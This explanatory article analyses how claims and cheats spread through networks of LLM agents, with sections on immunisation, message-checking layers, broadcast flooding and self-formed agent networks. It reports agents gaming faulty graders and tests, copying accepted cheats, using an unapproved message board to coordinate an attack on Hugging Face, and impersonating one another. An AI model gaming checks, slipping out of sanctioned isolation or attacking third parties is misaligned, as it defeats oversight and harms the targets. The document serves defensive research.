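Betweenness and clustering both run from 0 to 1. With a memory of 10, an agent whose betweenness is 0.1 above its graph's average matches its partners about 7 percentage points less often. An agent with one more link among its three neighbours, which raises its clustering by 1/3, matches them about 13 points more often. Higher betweenness went with a lower success rate in all eight graphs, and higher clustering went with a higher success rate in all six graphs where clustering differed between agents. The two effects probably overlap, since the neighbours of an agent between two groups are seldom linked to each other.

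This happens because a bridge's partners have conflicting conventions. Suppose an agent has two neighbours in its own group that say Q and a third in another group that says M. The game picks links at random, so a third of the agent's interactions are with the neighbour that says M. Its best strategy is to always say Q, which succeeds two thirds of the time, while an agent whose neighbours all say Q can succeed every time. The prompt doesn't identify the partner, so the agent can't say Q to one group and M to the other. An agent that could identify its partner might avoid much of the penalty.

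Mehdizadeh and Hilbert think the penalty is larger with longer memory because the agent then retains more incompatible experiences. A simpler explanation may be that longer memory also leaves more letters in use across the population, so more bridges connect groups that keep using different letters.

All the agents ran the same model in fixed positions, so the penalty comes from the position rather than from the kind of agent that ends up there. The result is for very small graphs and a task in which any letter is as good as another. But when one group is right and the other is wrong, an agent that hears both may be better placed than any other to notice.

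### Refusing, contradicting and removing

An agent at a bridge can stop a claim by refusing to relay it while passing on everything else. It can also contradict the claim, which gives its readers a reason to reject copies that reach them by other routes. An operator can instead remove the agent, which cuts all its links, including those that carry useful work.

If one exposure can convert an agent, an agent that refuses to pass on a claim blocks it as well as removing that agent would. Under a fractional threshold, refusal and removal can have opposite effects. Suppose an agent adopts a claim once 30% of its neighbours have, and one of its four neighbours has. That is only 25%, so the agent doesn't adopt. If the operator removes one of the three neighbours that haven't adopted, the fraction rises to one in three and the agent adopts. Shutting down honest agents during a cascade can therefore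 help it spread, because they no longer count among their neighbours' non-adopters.

### How many agents must be immune

An immune agent never adopts the claim or passes it on. If a random share g of agents is immune, each adopter converts on average R(1 − g) others instead of R, so cascades stop growing when

g > 1 − 1/R

*Immunization of complex networks* gives the same result in the form (λ − λ_c)/λ, where λ is the spreading rate and λ_c is the lowest rate at which an infection can persist. On large scale-free graphs with an exponent of 3 or less, λ_c is close to zero, so nearly everyone must be immune. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* uses this to explain why computer viruses survived for so long despite widespread antivirus software. Each user decides whether to install the software, which in effect immunises machines at random and misses many hubs.

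Blocking a cascade takes far fewer immunised agents when the best-connected are chosen first than when agents are chosen at random. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, removed nodes from a scale-free graph and a random graph, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the scale-free graph, removing a random 5% of nodes left the average path length unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. When they kept removing the best-connected nodes, the scale-free graph broke into small pieces after losing 18% of its nodes, and the random graph after losing 28%. A map of the Internet from that time broke up after losing 3%. Once a graph is in small pieces, even a claim that passes along every link can't spread far.

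The difficulty is knowing which agents are hubs. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) proposed a solution called acquaintance immunisation in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. It picks agents at random, asks each to name a random neighbour, and immunises that neighbour. An agent with many neighbours is more likely to be named, so the method tends to find hubs without measuring anyone's degree.

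Suppose the method makes r requests per agent on average. A neighbour with k links then never names a particular agent with probability e^(−r/k). Let ν be the average of this probability over neighbours reached along random links. With β the chance of passing the claim along a link, cascades stop growing once

β Σ [k(k − 1)p_k/⟨k⟩] ν^(k−2) e^(−2r/k) < 1

The last two factors on the left side account for the chance that agents along the route have not been immunised. Without them, the left side is the earlier formula for R. The share of agents immunised is 1 − Σ p_k ν^k.

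The table applies all three methods to the graphs with mean degree 4 used earlier to calculate R, with β = 0.5.

| Graph | R with nobody immune | Random agents | Random acquaintances | Best-connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular: every agent has 4 neighbours | 1.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 2 | 50% | 38% | 18% |
| 95% have 3 neighbours, 5% have 23 | 3.9 | 74% | 26% | 4.5% |

On the regular graph, the choice of method makes no difference because there are no hubs. On the graph with hubs, it changes the share of agents that must be immunised from about 75% to about 4.5%. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) likewise puts the share for acquaintance immunisation at 20–25%, which is better than random choice and worse than targeting. It also describes a method that uses only local information and works practically as well as targeting.

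A company that runs all its agents can count their links from the message logs. Acquaintance immunisation is more useful on an open platform, where no single operator sees everything. Cohen and colleagues also expect it to be harder to manipulate, because nodes are chosen based on other nodes' reports rather than their own. When links run one way, it is better to ask each agent for one of its sources than for one of its readers, because this finds the agents that many others read.

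Degree is a poor guide when the important agent is a bridge. In the thirteen-agent graph, agent X connects two groups of six, so making X immune confines any claim to one group. But X has the fewest neighbours, so targeting by degree would immunise it last. Acquaintance immunisation is half as likely to pick X as a random draw, because X's only two neighbours have four links each. Targeting by betweenness picks X first, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) ranks that strategy among the most effective, but it requires a map of the whole network.

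### Warnings against a cheat

Immune agents that stay silent remove only themselves from the cascade. In Vaid's networks of 256 coding agents, 64 planted honest agents never cheated on the faulty test. When they stayed silent, cheating among the live agents reached 30% three rounds after the first cheat. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the rate at that point was 12%, about the same as in the first round of the silent networks.

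The silent agents had little effect for two likely reasons. First, if their positions were random, making a quarter of the population immune lowers R by only a quarter. Second, they submitted correct code that visibly failed, and in a separate experiment seeing honest teammates fail led some agents to cheat. The silent agents may therefore have slightly increased cheating, while a warning explained the failure. It's not clear why 12% still cheated. If warnings reached only the honest agents' six neighbours, about 18% of live agents would have had no honest neighbour, which could explain some of the remaining cheating.

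In Vaid's experiments with teams, when there was one cheater among six teammates and no labels in the shared record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The first warning cut cheating to about a fifth. If the second independently had the same effect, it would leave between 2 and 3 cheaters, close to the 2 observed. This is the reverse of complex contagion, where a second source matters more than the first.

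Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted. In the second case, the warning still cut the odds of cheating to about a seventh, but nearly every agent would have cheated without it.

Where the warning appeared may also matter. In the team chat, it cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. An honest agent's note above its own code in the shared record barely reduced copying, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. However, that record labelled the cheat as accepted, while the record in the chat experiment had no labels, so the labels may explain part of the difference. A note admitting that the visible test was faulty, placed in an accepted record, did cut the share of agents that copied the cheat by about half for gpt-4.1 (86% to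 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% to 32%), but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

Vaid recommends that warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work, and that code pass hidden tests before it is marked as accepted. Acting early also leaves less work to undo. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, an intervention at the second step came after one round of work that used a planted error, while an intervention at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds. These figures don't show that late corrections fail.

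### Checking every message

Warnings depend on an agent noticing the problem. Xie and colleagues instead built a layer that sits between agents and checks each message before delivery, without changing the graph. It splits the message into individual claims and compares each with a record of claims already confirmed. The layer passes a claim that follows from the record, but returns one that contradicts it to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. If the contradiction remains after a limited number of attempts, the layer drops the claim and delivers the rest of the message.

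Most of the design deals with claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. In Speed mode, which uses the fewest resources, the layer forwards these claims tagged as uncertain. In Balanced mode, it looks up evidence for those from hubs, meaning agents that combine, summarise or decide. In Strict mode, it looks up evidence for all of them.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on one chain, one shared conversation and one star, using both plain false claims and false claims written to sound official. They compared it with self-reflection, in which agents review their own output, with AGrail, which filters whole messages, and with a control-flow guard, which checks whether one agent may act after another.

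| Method | No false claim in the final output | Usable output with no false claim | Tokens per such output | Seconds per such output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

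The reported figure of at least 89% of runs in which the layer prevents final adoption is an average for the Speed mode. It includes the plain false claims, which seldom succeeded even against undefended teams. Without them, the averages are 86% for Speed, 90% for Balanced and 93% for Strict. The worst single result was 58%, for Speed in LangGraph, the star network, against claims presented as company policy. In a separate test, undefended runs used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. By comparison, Speed uses roughly three times as many tokens and Strict almost eight times as many.

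The benefit of checking hubs first depends on the graph. In LangGraph, Balanced raised the 58% to 86%, as high as Strict, but used nearly as many tokens. In AutoGen, where all agents share one conversation, Balanced used as many tokens as Speed and did no better, presumably because there was hardly a hub to check. In MetaGPT, where the agents form a chain, Balanced fell between the other two modes. It used less than half the tokens of Strict but let through more of the claims presented as policy (12%, against 5% for Strict and 15% for Speed).

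Detecting a false claim or a cheat is of little use if other agents can still see it. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but switched off the step that holds messages back, only 3% of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2% with no defence. Similarly, Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code where other agents could read it.

These results come from teams of four agents and a fact-checker that could consult a knowledge base the researchers had built. Deployed teams often work on questions that no reference source answers. More claims would then remain uncertain, and Strict would have little advantage over Speed.

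### When the gatekeeper blocks true claims

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the false claim out of the final output in more than three quarters of runs, but few of those runs produced anything usable. A gatekeeper that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only blocked errors.

If false claims are rare, even an accurate gatekeeper blocks more true claims than false ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a gatekeeper blocks 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. It blocks 9 false claims and about 50 true ones. In a chain of five such gatekeepers, 77% of true claims reach the end. The first gatekeeper provides most of the benefit by reducing the number of false claims from 10 to one on average, but each later one still blocks 5% of the remaining true claims. The later gatekeepers add even less benefit if they run the same model and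 make the same mistakes.

Placing gatekeepers side by side has the opposite effect. Suppose two groups are connected by two separate bridges, each with its own gatekeeper. A true claim fails to cross only if both gatekeepers block it, while a false claim crosses if either one passes it. If their errors are independent, true claims are blocked 0.25% of the time, and false claims get through 19% of the time instead of 10%. An operator has to decide which mistake is worse. If agents adopt a claim only after two neighbours have adopted it, a single bridge may stop both true and false claims before any gatekeeper reads them.

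Tagging a doubtful claim loses less information than blocking it, because the reader still sees the claim and can weigh it. The first screen in Xie and colleagues' layer is deliberately cautious, to keep unsupported claims from passing as confirmed. It wrongly treated 2.3% of unsupported statements as confirmed, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini, but it also marked more sound statements as uncertain. The Speed mode still delivers sound statements marked this way.

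Gatekeepers do the most harm when they block a correction. The layer returns any message that contradicts a confirmed claim to its author, so if it confirms an error, it will also return accurate corrections of that error. Similarly, the accepted label in Vaid's experiments made agents largely disregard a true warning. Gatekeepers therefore need a way to reopen what they have approved. Vaid's experiments included a simple version, an audit line that reversed an acceptance. It reduced copying, but most agents still copied the cheat.

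## How one broadcasting agent can flood a network

A broadcast node is an agent or shared channel whose output reaches most of the population directly. A claim it sends can therefore gain many adopters even if none of them passes it on. A gatekeeper at a bridge cannot stop the claim from reaching these readers, because it does not have to cross the bridge to get to them.

### One writer, a shared board and a ranked feed

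Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of adopting a claim each time it reads it. An agent that broadcasts the claim to 1,000 readers gains about 50 adopters in one step. An agent that sends it to four contacts gains 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 adopters on average. If each adopter can then pass the claim to three more agents, it gains another 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 adopters on average, which brings the expected total to 0.2/(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.24. Matching the broadcaster's first step would take more than 200 agents with four contacts each.

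A low reproduction number doesn't rule out a large number of adopters, because a broadcaster can reach most of them directly. The reproduction number here is only 0.15, so chains soon die out. If the broadcaster's 50 adopters have three further contacts each, the chains they start add only about nine adopters.

When only one agent writes, the number of adopters grows in proportion to the number of readers and then stops growing unless the writer repeats itself. If each post had an independent 5% chance of converting each reader, 14 posts would convert about half of them.

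On a shared board, every agent can post, so each adopter becomes a broadcaster too. The first post again converts about 50 of 1,000 readers. If all 50 then post the claim, each of the other 950 agents sees 50 posts and has a 92% chance of adopting. Nearly all the remaining agents adopt in the round after that. The reproduction number is 50 at the start, and a cascade can grow whenever a single post has more than a 0.1% chance of converting a reader.

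This rapid growth requires agents to read everything on the board. If 1,000 agents each post once per round and read ten posts picked at random, each post gets ten readers and converts 0.5 agents on average. The reproduction number falls from 50 to 0.5, even though any agent could still read any other agent's posts. A claim therefore has its best chance of taking over a board when few agents are posting.

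A ranked feed decides which posts agents read. Suppose it shows all 1,000 agents the same ten posts. The total is still 10,000 reads, as on the busy board, but ten posts get 1,000 readers each and the other 990 get none. If the ranking rewards likes or replies, a few early ones can bring a post more readers, who then add more. This can make an agent with few followers a broadcast node for one post.

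| How 1,000 agents read | Readers of one post | Adopters it gains directly |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary seed with four contacts | 4 | 0.2 |
| One writer that everyone reads | 1,000 | 50 |
| Quiet shared board | 1,000 | 50, each of which can do the same |
| Busy board, each agent reads ten random posts | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ranked feed, everyone sees the same ten of 1,000 posts | 1,000 or none | 50 or none |

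### Telling a broadcast from a chain

The number of adopters doesn't reveal whether a claim spread by broadcast or from agent to agent. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that does. It starts from the cascade tree, which links each adopter to the agent it got the claim from. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of adopters in this tree:

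ν(T) = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of agents in tree T, including the seed, and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between agents i and j. In a pure broadcast, each adopter is one link from the broadcaster and two links from every other adopter, so the average is 2 − 2/n, which stays close to 2 however large the broadcast is.

| Cascade of 50 agents | Structural virality |
|---|---|
| One agent converts 49 | 1.96 |
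| One agent converts 7, and each of those converts 6 | 3.40 |
| Each agent converts one other, in a chain | 17 |

Goel and colleagues first considered simpler measures than structural virality. The depth of the tree is misleading because one long branch makes a huge broadcast look viral. The average distance from the seed is misleading when a claim passes along a chain to an agent with a large audience, because most adopters are then far from the seed even though a single agent converted them. Structural virality can also be misleading, since two broadcasts joined by a long path get a high score.

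They applied the measure to about a billion cascades of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter. Popular content spread through every mixture of broadcast and chain, but structural virality was usually low, and larger cascades didn't score higher. How popular something became depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) likewise attributes very large cascades mainly to broadcasting. A modest difference in score can reflect a large difference in how a claim spread. The survey compares two cascades of about 200 posts each, a pure broadcast that scores about 2.0 and a cascade with many indirect adopters that scores about 2.6.

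The score also ignores where the claim began, a weakness that *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) points out. If a lead agent invents a false claim and sends it to 49 helpers, the score is 1.96. The score is also 1.96 if a helper invents the claim and the lead agent adopts it and tells the other 48, because the tree has the same shape. An operator looking for the source of an error needs to tell these cases apart.

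On a shared board, it can be impossible to tell which agent converted which. In the quiet-board example, most adopters saw about 50 posts with the same claim. Crediting the first post for every adoption gives a structural virality of about 2, while dividing the second round's adopters evenly among the 50 later posters gives about 3.9. Large cascades also had low structural virality in the dense networks simulated in *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024), because agents had so many neighbours that content could reach every receptive agent in a few steps. A score near 2 is therefore good evidence of a single broadcaster only if the network is sparse and the log records what each agent read.

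### Flooding by volume

An agent with no special position in the network can dominate what others read by posting more. Suppose 100 agents post once each and another agent posts 100 times. In an unranked feed, half of the 200 posts come from that agent. A reader that opens ten posts at random sees an average of five from that agent, but has only a 5% chance of seeing any particular other agent's post.

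If each post has an independent 5% chance of converting a reader, an agent that posts a claim once converts 5% of its readers, and an agent that posts it five times converts about 23%. Flooding might achieve much less under complex contagion, where agents adopt a claim only after hearing it from more than one source, because five posts by one author still count as one source. But an operator with several accounts can look like several sources, and agents that wait for a second opinion may accept a claim that one operator has made twice.

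Limiting each account to one post would cut the flooding agent's share from half to about 1%, but an operator with 100 accounts would again supply half of the posts. This was a practical problem on Moltbook, the social platform for agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, cites the security company Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. If each agent posted once, an owner of 88 agents competing with 100 owners of one agent each would write 47% of the posts. A limit on volume therefore has to apply to owners as well as to accounts.

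### The Moltbook floods

Li collected 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from Moltbook's first ten days, in January and February 2026. Four of the 22,020 accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments. They averaged about 33,000 comments each, compared with about 12 for the rest. Nearly all their dated comments (99.8%) came on 5 February, at an average of 82 per minute.

The accounts mostly commented on new posts, about 12 minutes after they appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for comments in general. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they chose had fewer than ten upvotes. Agents that open a post later may be more likely to see an early comment, so the accounts may have gained visibility from the timing of their comments as well as the number.

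Li attributes all four accounts to one human operator. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The shared burst on 5 February also supports this attribution. But separate scripts watching for new posts could also comment within seconds of each other, so the timing makes a single operator likely but doesn't prove it.

According to Li, Moltbook had no rate limits to stop an operator from posting thousands of times per minute, and anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. A security breach took the platform offline on 31 January, and when it restarted on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents. (Li calls this a 44-hour outage, but the times in the study are about 68 hours apart.) The largest flood came two days after the restart, so making owners reconnect did not stop the flooding.

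The content of posts also changed. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% of the total before the breach to 28.0% after the restart. Technical posts rose by 33.4%, while casual social posts fell by 59.8%. Li suggests that operators with something to sell had the strongest reason to reconnect quickly.

Li also reports that humans were prompting most of the agents that returned first. An agent running by itself wakes on a regular schedule, but 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular gaps between their posts, compared with 36.9% overall. The outage could have produced much of this irregularity, though. If an agent posts every four hours but has one 68-hour gap in a record of eleven, the standard deviation of its gaps is almost twice their mean. Li's method would classify that agent as irregular, and Li describes no correction for the outage.

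Other floods came before and after this one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies two apparent spam campaigns on 31 January that made 7,179 posts, probably under one operator. In early February, Moltbook began checking that accounts belonged to agents, but this doesn't stop a genuine agent from posting constantly. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the most active tenth of authors wrote 78.1% of posts over 15 days in April and May. The busiest posted 6,384 times, or once every 3.4 minutes on average. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) is a larger collection, in which the median posting agent made 4 posts and the most active made 14,165.

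The volume of posts is a poor measure of reach, because a flood can fill places that few agents read. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about half of all stored comments under 0.8% of posts. An agent that didn't open those threads would have missed millions of comments. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 63.4% of posts were in a single community, and that 64.1% of that community's posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The platform's instructions to agents used this community in their examples, so agents also posted there by default. Flooding the default community is probably more effective than flooding a random one, since agents that follow the defaults may read it too.

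There is little sign that agents passed the flooded material on to each other. In Li's data, 27.8% of direct replies to posts were strongly promotional, compared with 7.2% of replies to those replies and 4.3% one level further down. This pattern is consistent with a broadcast that reached readers who mostly did not repeat it. The evidence is weak, because an agent could adopt a claim and repeat it in a new post instead of a reply, and none of these studies recorded what each agent read.

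Li makes a stronger claim, that human influence halves with every 0.65 levels of replies. But the decline in the analysis is mostly in message length. In threads that humans had apparently prompted, messages went from 108 words at the top to 19 two levels down. In threads from apparently autonomous agents, they went from 113 to 22. Since messages shortened in the same way in both, the 0.65 figure probably reflects replies getting shorter rather than human influence fading.

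### A persuader at the most-followed node

Researchers can record exposure directly in experiments. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents on five small networks of 18 to 42 nodes, copied from follow links on Twitter. A persuader at the most-followed node argued for a policy, such as a carbon tax, for ten rounds. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second persuader, placed relatively far away, argued for the opposite. The runs covered 55 policies and four models.

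Agents read a ranked feed of up to ten posts, each with up to ten recent replies or reposts. The ranking depended on a post's age and its number of likes, reposts and comments. Posts by agents they followed were always eligible for the feed, and any other post had a 30% chance. The persuader could therefore reach agents that didn't follow it. If it posted once in each of the ten rounds and each post had a separate 30% chance, 97% of non-followers would have at least one of its posts eligible for their feeds.

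After each round, the researchers measured every agent's belief on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers. The table shows the share of agents whose belief rose by at least 0.10. The densest network had 65% of all possible links, and the others had 10–26%.

| Model | Lone persuader, densest network | Lone persuader, other networks | With a rival, densest network | With a rival, other networks |
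|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

A lone persuader moved fewer agents in the densest network than in the others with all four models, but the order reversed when it had a rival. *Belief Cascades* suggests that other agents' posts drown out a lone broadcaster when everyone reads nearly everyone, and that dense links reinforce whichever side takes the lead when there are two.

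The agents' starting beliefs could explain the first result more simply. The experiment assigned stronger initial agreement to agents closer to the persuader in the network. With a lone persuader, nearly every agent in the densest network began by agreeing somewhat or strongly, and an agent that starts at 0.95 can't rise by 0.10. With a rival, starting beliefs centred on 0.5, which left room to move in both directions. The reversal could therefore come from where agents began rather than how densely they were linked. Assigning starting beliefs at random would separate the two explanations, and testing several dense networks would be better than testing one.

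The researchers also compared direct exposure, where an agent saw a persuader's own posts, with relays, where another agent that currently sided with the persuader passed on its position. For each kind, they estimated how much an agent's belief changed in the next round with each additional exposure.

| With two persuaders | Change in belief per direct exposure | Change per relay |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader in favour | +0.0025 to +0.0055 | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
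| Persuader against | −0.0037 to −0.0069 | −0.0004 to −0.0053 |

A single exposure did little, but agents saw about 50 posts from each persuader over the ten rounds. Across the four models, total exposure to the persuader for the policy was associated with a rise of 0.16 to 0.26, and total exposure to the one against it with a fall of 0.22 to 0.32. Relays against the policy added a further fall of 0.015 to 0.053. One relay mattered as much as one direct exposure only with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

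These are associations, because the experiment didn't assign exposures at random. An agent that is already changing its mind may comment on different posts, which changes the posts it sees next. The estimates for direct exposure kept their direction under every set of statistical controls. The estimates for relays were less stable, and the one for relays against the policy was no longer statistically significant under one set of controls.

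With a lone persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently associated with belief, even though most agents outside the densest network moved towards the persuader. If all agents see a similar number of its posts, the effect of one more post is hard to estimate. The models might also have drifted towards agreement without a persuader, and the main experiment had no runs without one to rule this out. In a small follow-up, the researchers reversed the opening post on four topics. With GPT-4.1 and a lone persuader, the average change in belief went from +0.049 to −0.107, so the broadcast mattered. With GPT-4o, the change only shrank, from +0.056 to +0.008.

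Agents rarely announced that they had changed their minds (only 0.18% of their messages did so), so an operator who counted converts from posts alone would miss most of them.

### Two shared channels in 2026

Two incidents show how quickly a cascade can grow when agents share a channel. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the automatic grader, the system added it to the library for all the agents to study.

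The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. One of them then found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes no unsolved problems were left. The library automatically broadcast every accepted submission. It also presented the cheat as accepted work, and Vaid's coding agents copied cheats especially often when they saw that the system had accepted them.

The cheating spread to 14% of the agents, which is a small cascade by the usual measure. It still used up the remaining problems because all the agents were drawing on the same set. About a quarter of the agents objected by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints. The library probably helped the objectors too, since any agent could open the suspicious proofs. This was a single run with no comparison, so it can't show how much slower the cheat would have spread through direct messages alone.

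The other incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them used a message board that nobody had planned or approved, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

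Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. Three days later, a project to attack the AI company Hugging Face spread through the board even faster. About 20% of the active agents were taking part when one agent posted that it had reproduced another's early success. Hundreds then switched to the project, and over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period eventually joined. The second report may have acted like the second source in complex contagion, though it was also evidence that the method worked. The 90% figure covers only agents already using the board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never used it.

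The board was a broadcast channel that every agent could post to, but some agents had far more influence than others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Recipients often divided their assignments and passed parts on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

It also became too crowded to read. One agent had trouble because the top level held so many entries, so it created a mailbox and asked others to leave messages there. Another agent had tried the same thing about five hours earlier, but nobody ever used its mailbox. This time the idea spread. One agent copied it after looking inside a mailbox that was seven minutes old, and by 13 July agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. The agents had begun to replace a channel that everyone read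 with routes between particular agents, which reduces how many others see each post.

The board had no way to verify who had written a message, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, but they signed only 429 messages in the period the investigators examined. With unsigned messages, an agent that saw the same claim under three names couldn't be sure that three agents had written it.

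Activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The board would probably have become quieter even if the coordinators had kept running, because so many ordinary agents stopped, and the attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the group depended on its coordinators.

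## The networks that AI agents form by themselves

When agents choose their own contacts, a few of them end up with very many neighbours, and the network doesn't exactly match any textbook graph. The links are much too uneven for a random graph or a Watts–Strogatz small-world graph. Scale-free graphs also have a few highly connected nodes, but the degrees in agents' networks rarely follow a strict power law. In some experiments, a handful of agents collect nearly all the links, so the network is closer to a star.

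### From a choice of partner to a hub

In the Barabási–Albert model, a new agent links to existing agents with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. A more general rule makes the chance of choosing an agent with k links proportional to k^μ, where μ sets how strongly the number of links affects the choice. Suppose a new agent chooses one of three agents, with 10, 5 and 1 links.

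| μ | Chance for 10 links | For 5 links | For 1 link | Graph that grows from many such choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | random, with no large hubs |
| 0.5 | 49% | 35% | 16% | uneven, but less so than a power law |
| 1 | 63% | 31% | 6% | scale-free |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 1% | a few agents get nearly all the links |

Each newcomer's choice affects the next one's. With μ = 1, the agent with 10 links has a 61% chance of attracting the next newcomer if the current one picks it, and a 56% chance if the current one picks the agent with 5 links. An agent with a small early lead can therefore grow into a hub.

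A language model picks names from a list of agents without calculating these chances, but if it tends to pick popular agents, the effect is the same. The first test of this, *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023), is now dated because it used GPT-3.5. Agents joined a simulated social network one at a time, and each newcomer saw all the existing agents in random order, under random three-character names.

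| | Numbers of friends shown | Numbers of friends hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their names | a few agents get nearly all the links | very uneven degrees, unrelated to an agent's age |
| Names reshuffled at every step | roughly scale-free | similar to a random graph |

GPT-3.5 preferred some letter combinations, so an agent could become a hub just because of its name. Reshuffling the names removed that advantage. The network was roughly scale-free, with a fitted degree exponent of 1.93. A Barabási–Albert graph, in which new nodes link to existing ones in proportion to their degree, has an exponent of 3, so the agents' degrees were more unequal than that rule would produce.

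Later models favour popularity even more strongly. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected over a million choices from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku. When the models saw only how many links each agent had, their choices were closer to always picking the best-connected agents than to the proportional rule. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest, as one explanation, that the models had no other information to use. When the models also saw a trait such as age or politics, agents often chose others like themselves, and political and religious traits split the network most.

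Hub size also depends on the length of the list shown to each newcomer, which was 10 or 50 randomly chosen agents. Suppose one agent gets a link every time it appears on a list of 50. Once the network has n agents, that agent appears with probability 50/n, so it has about 50 + 50 ln(1,500/50) ≈ 220 links by the time the network reaches 1,500 agents. With lists of 10, it has only about 60. Under the proportional rule with two links per newcomer, the oldest agent would have about 77. A model that always picks the most popular agent can therefore produce smaller hubs than the proportional rule if the lists are short. The design of the list may affect the hubs as much as the model does.

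### Who becomes central

Agents usually have better reasons to choose a partner than the partner's popularity. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave agents two tasks. In one, each agent held one of five pieces of text needed to answer a question. In the other, agents debated. The testbed had 100 agents. Each network started with four unconnected agents, two from each of two types, and grew over 100 steps.

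To form a link, one agent writes a paragraph asking another to work with it. The recipient accepts or refuses, and if it accepts, it decides how many tokens, extra rounds of messages and how much reasoning effort to grant. Zhang and Krishnamurthy model this decision for a source u and a recipient v as

w(u, v) = max(0, (q_v · k_u / √r) z_u)

Here q_v is a list of r numbers describing what v needs, and k_u is a list of the same length describing what u offers. Their product is large when u offers what v needs. The last term, z_u, converts the match into tokens, rounds and effort. The formula is modeled on the attention mechanism in language models.

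The fitted decisions then predict each type's share Θ of all communication so far:

Θ(t + 1) = Θ(t) + [Δ(t + 1) − Θ(t)]/(t + 1)

Δ is the type's share of the communication added in the latest step, so Θ is a running average and changes less and less. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that Θ settles at the same value regardless of what happened early on, as long as a type's current share doesn't affect its next gains too strongly. The predictions had a relative squared error of about 10% for a mixture of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 13% for a mixture of two Gemini models.

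Zhang and Krishnamurthy call a type of agent central if it sends much more than it receives. When the types were a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the larger one usually became central. But assigned roles could outweigh ability. Agents told to explain became more central than agents told to verify, and agents that argued for a position became more central than their opponents. This happened when all agents ran the same model, and even when the less central role had the stronger model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, in which agents that are at least as capable as others stay at the edge of the network.

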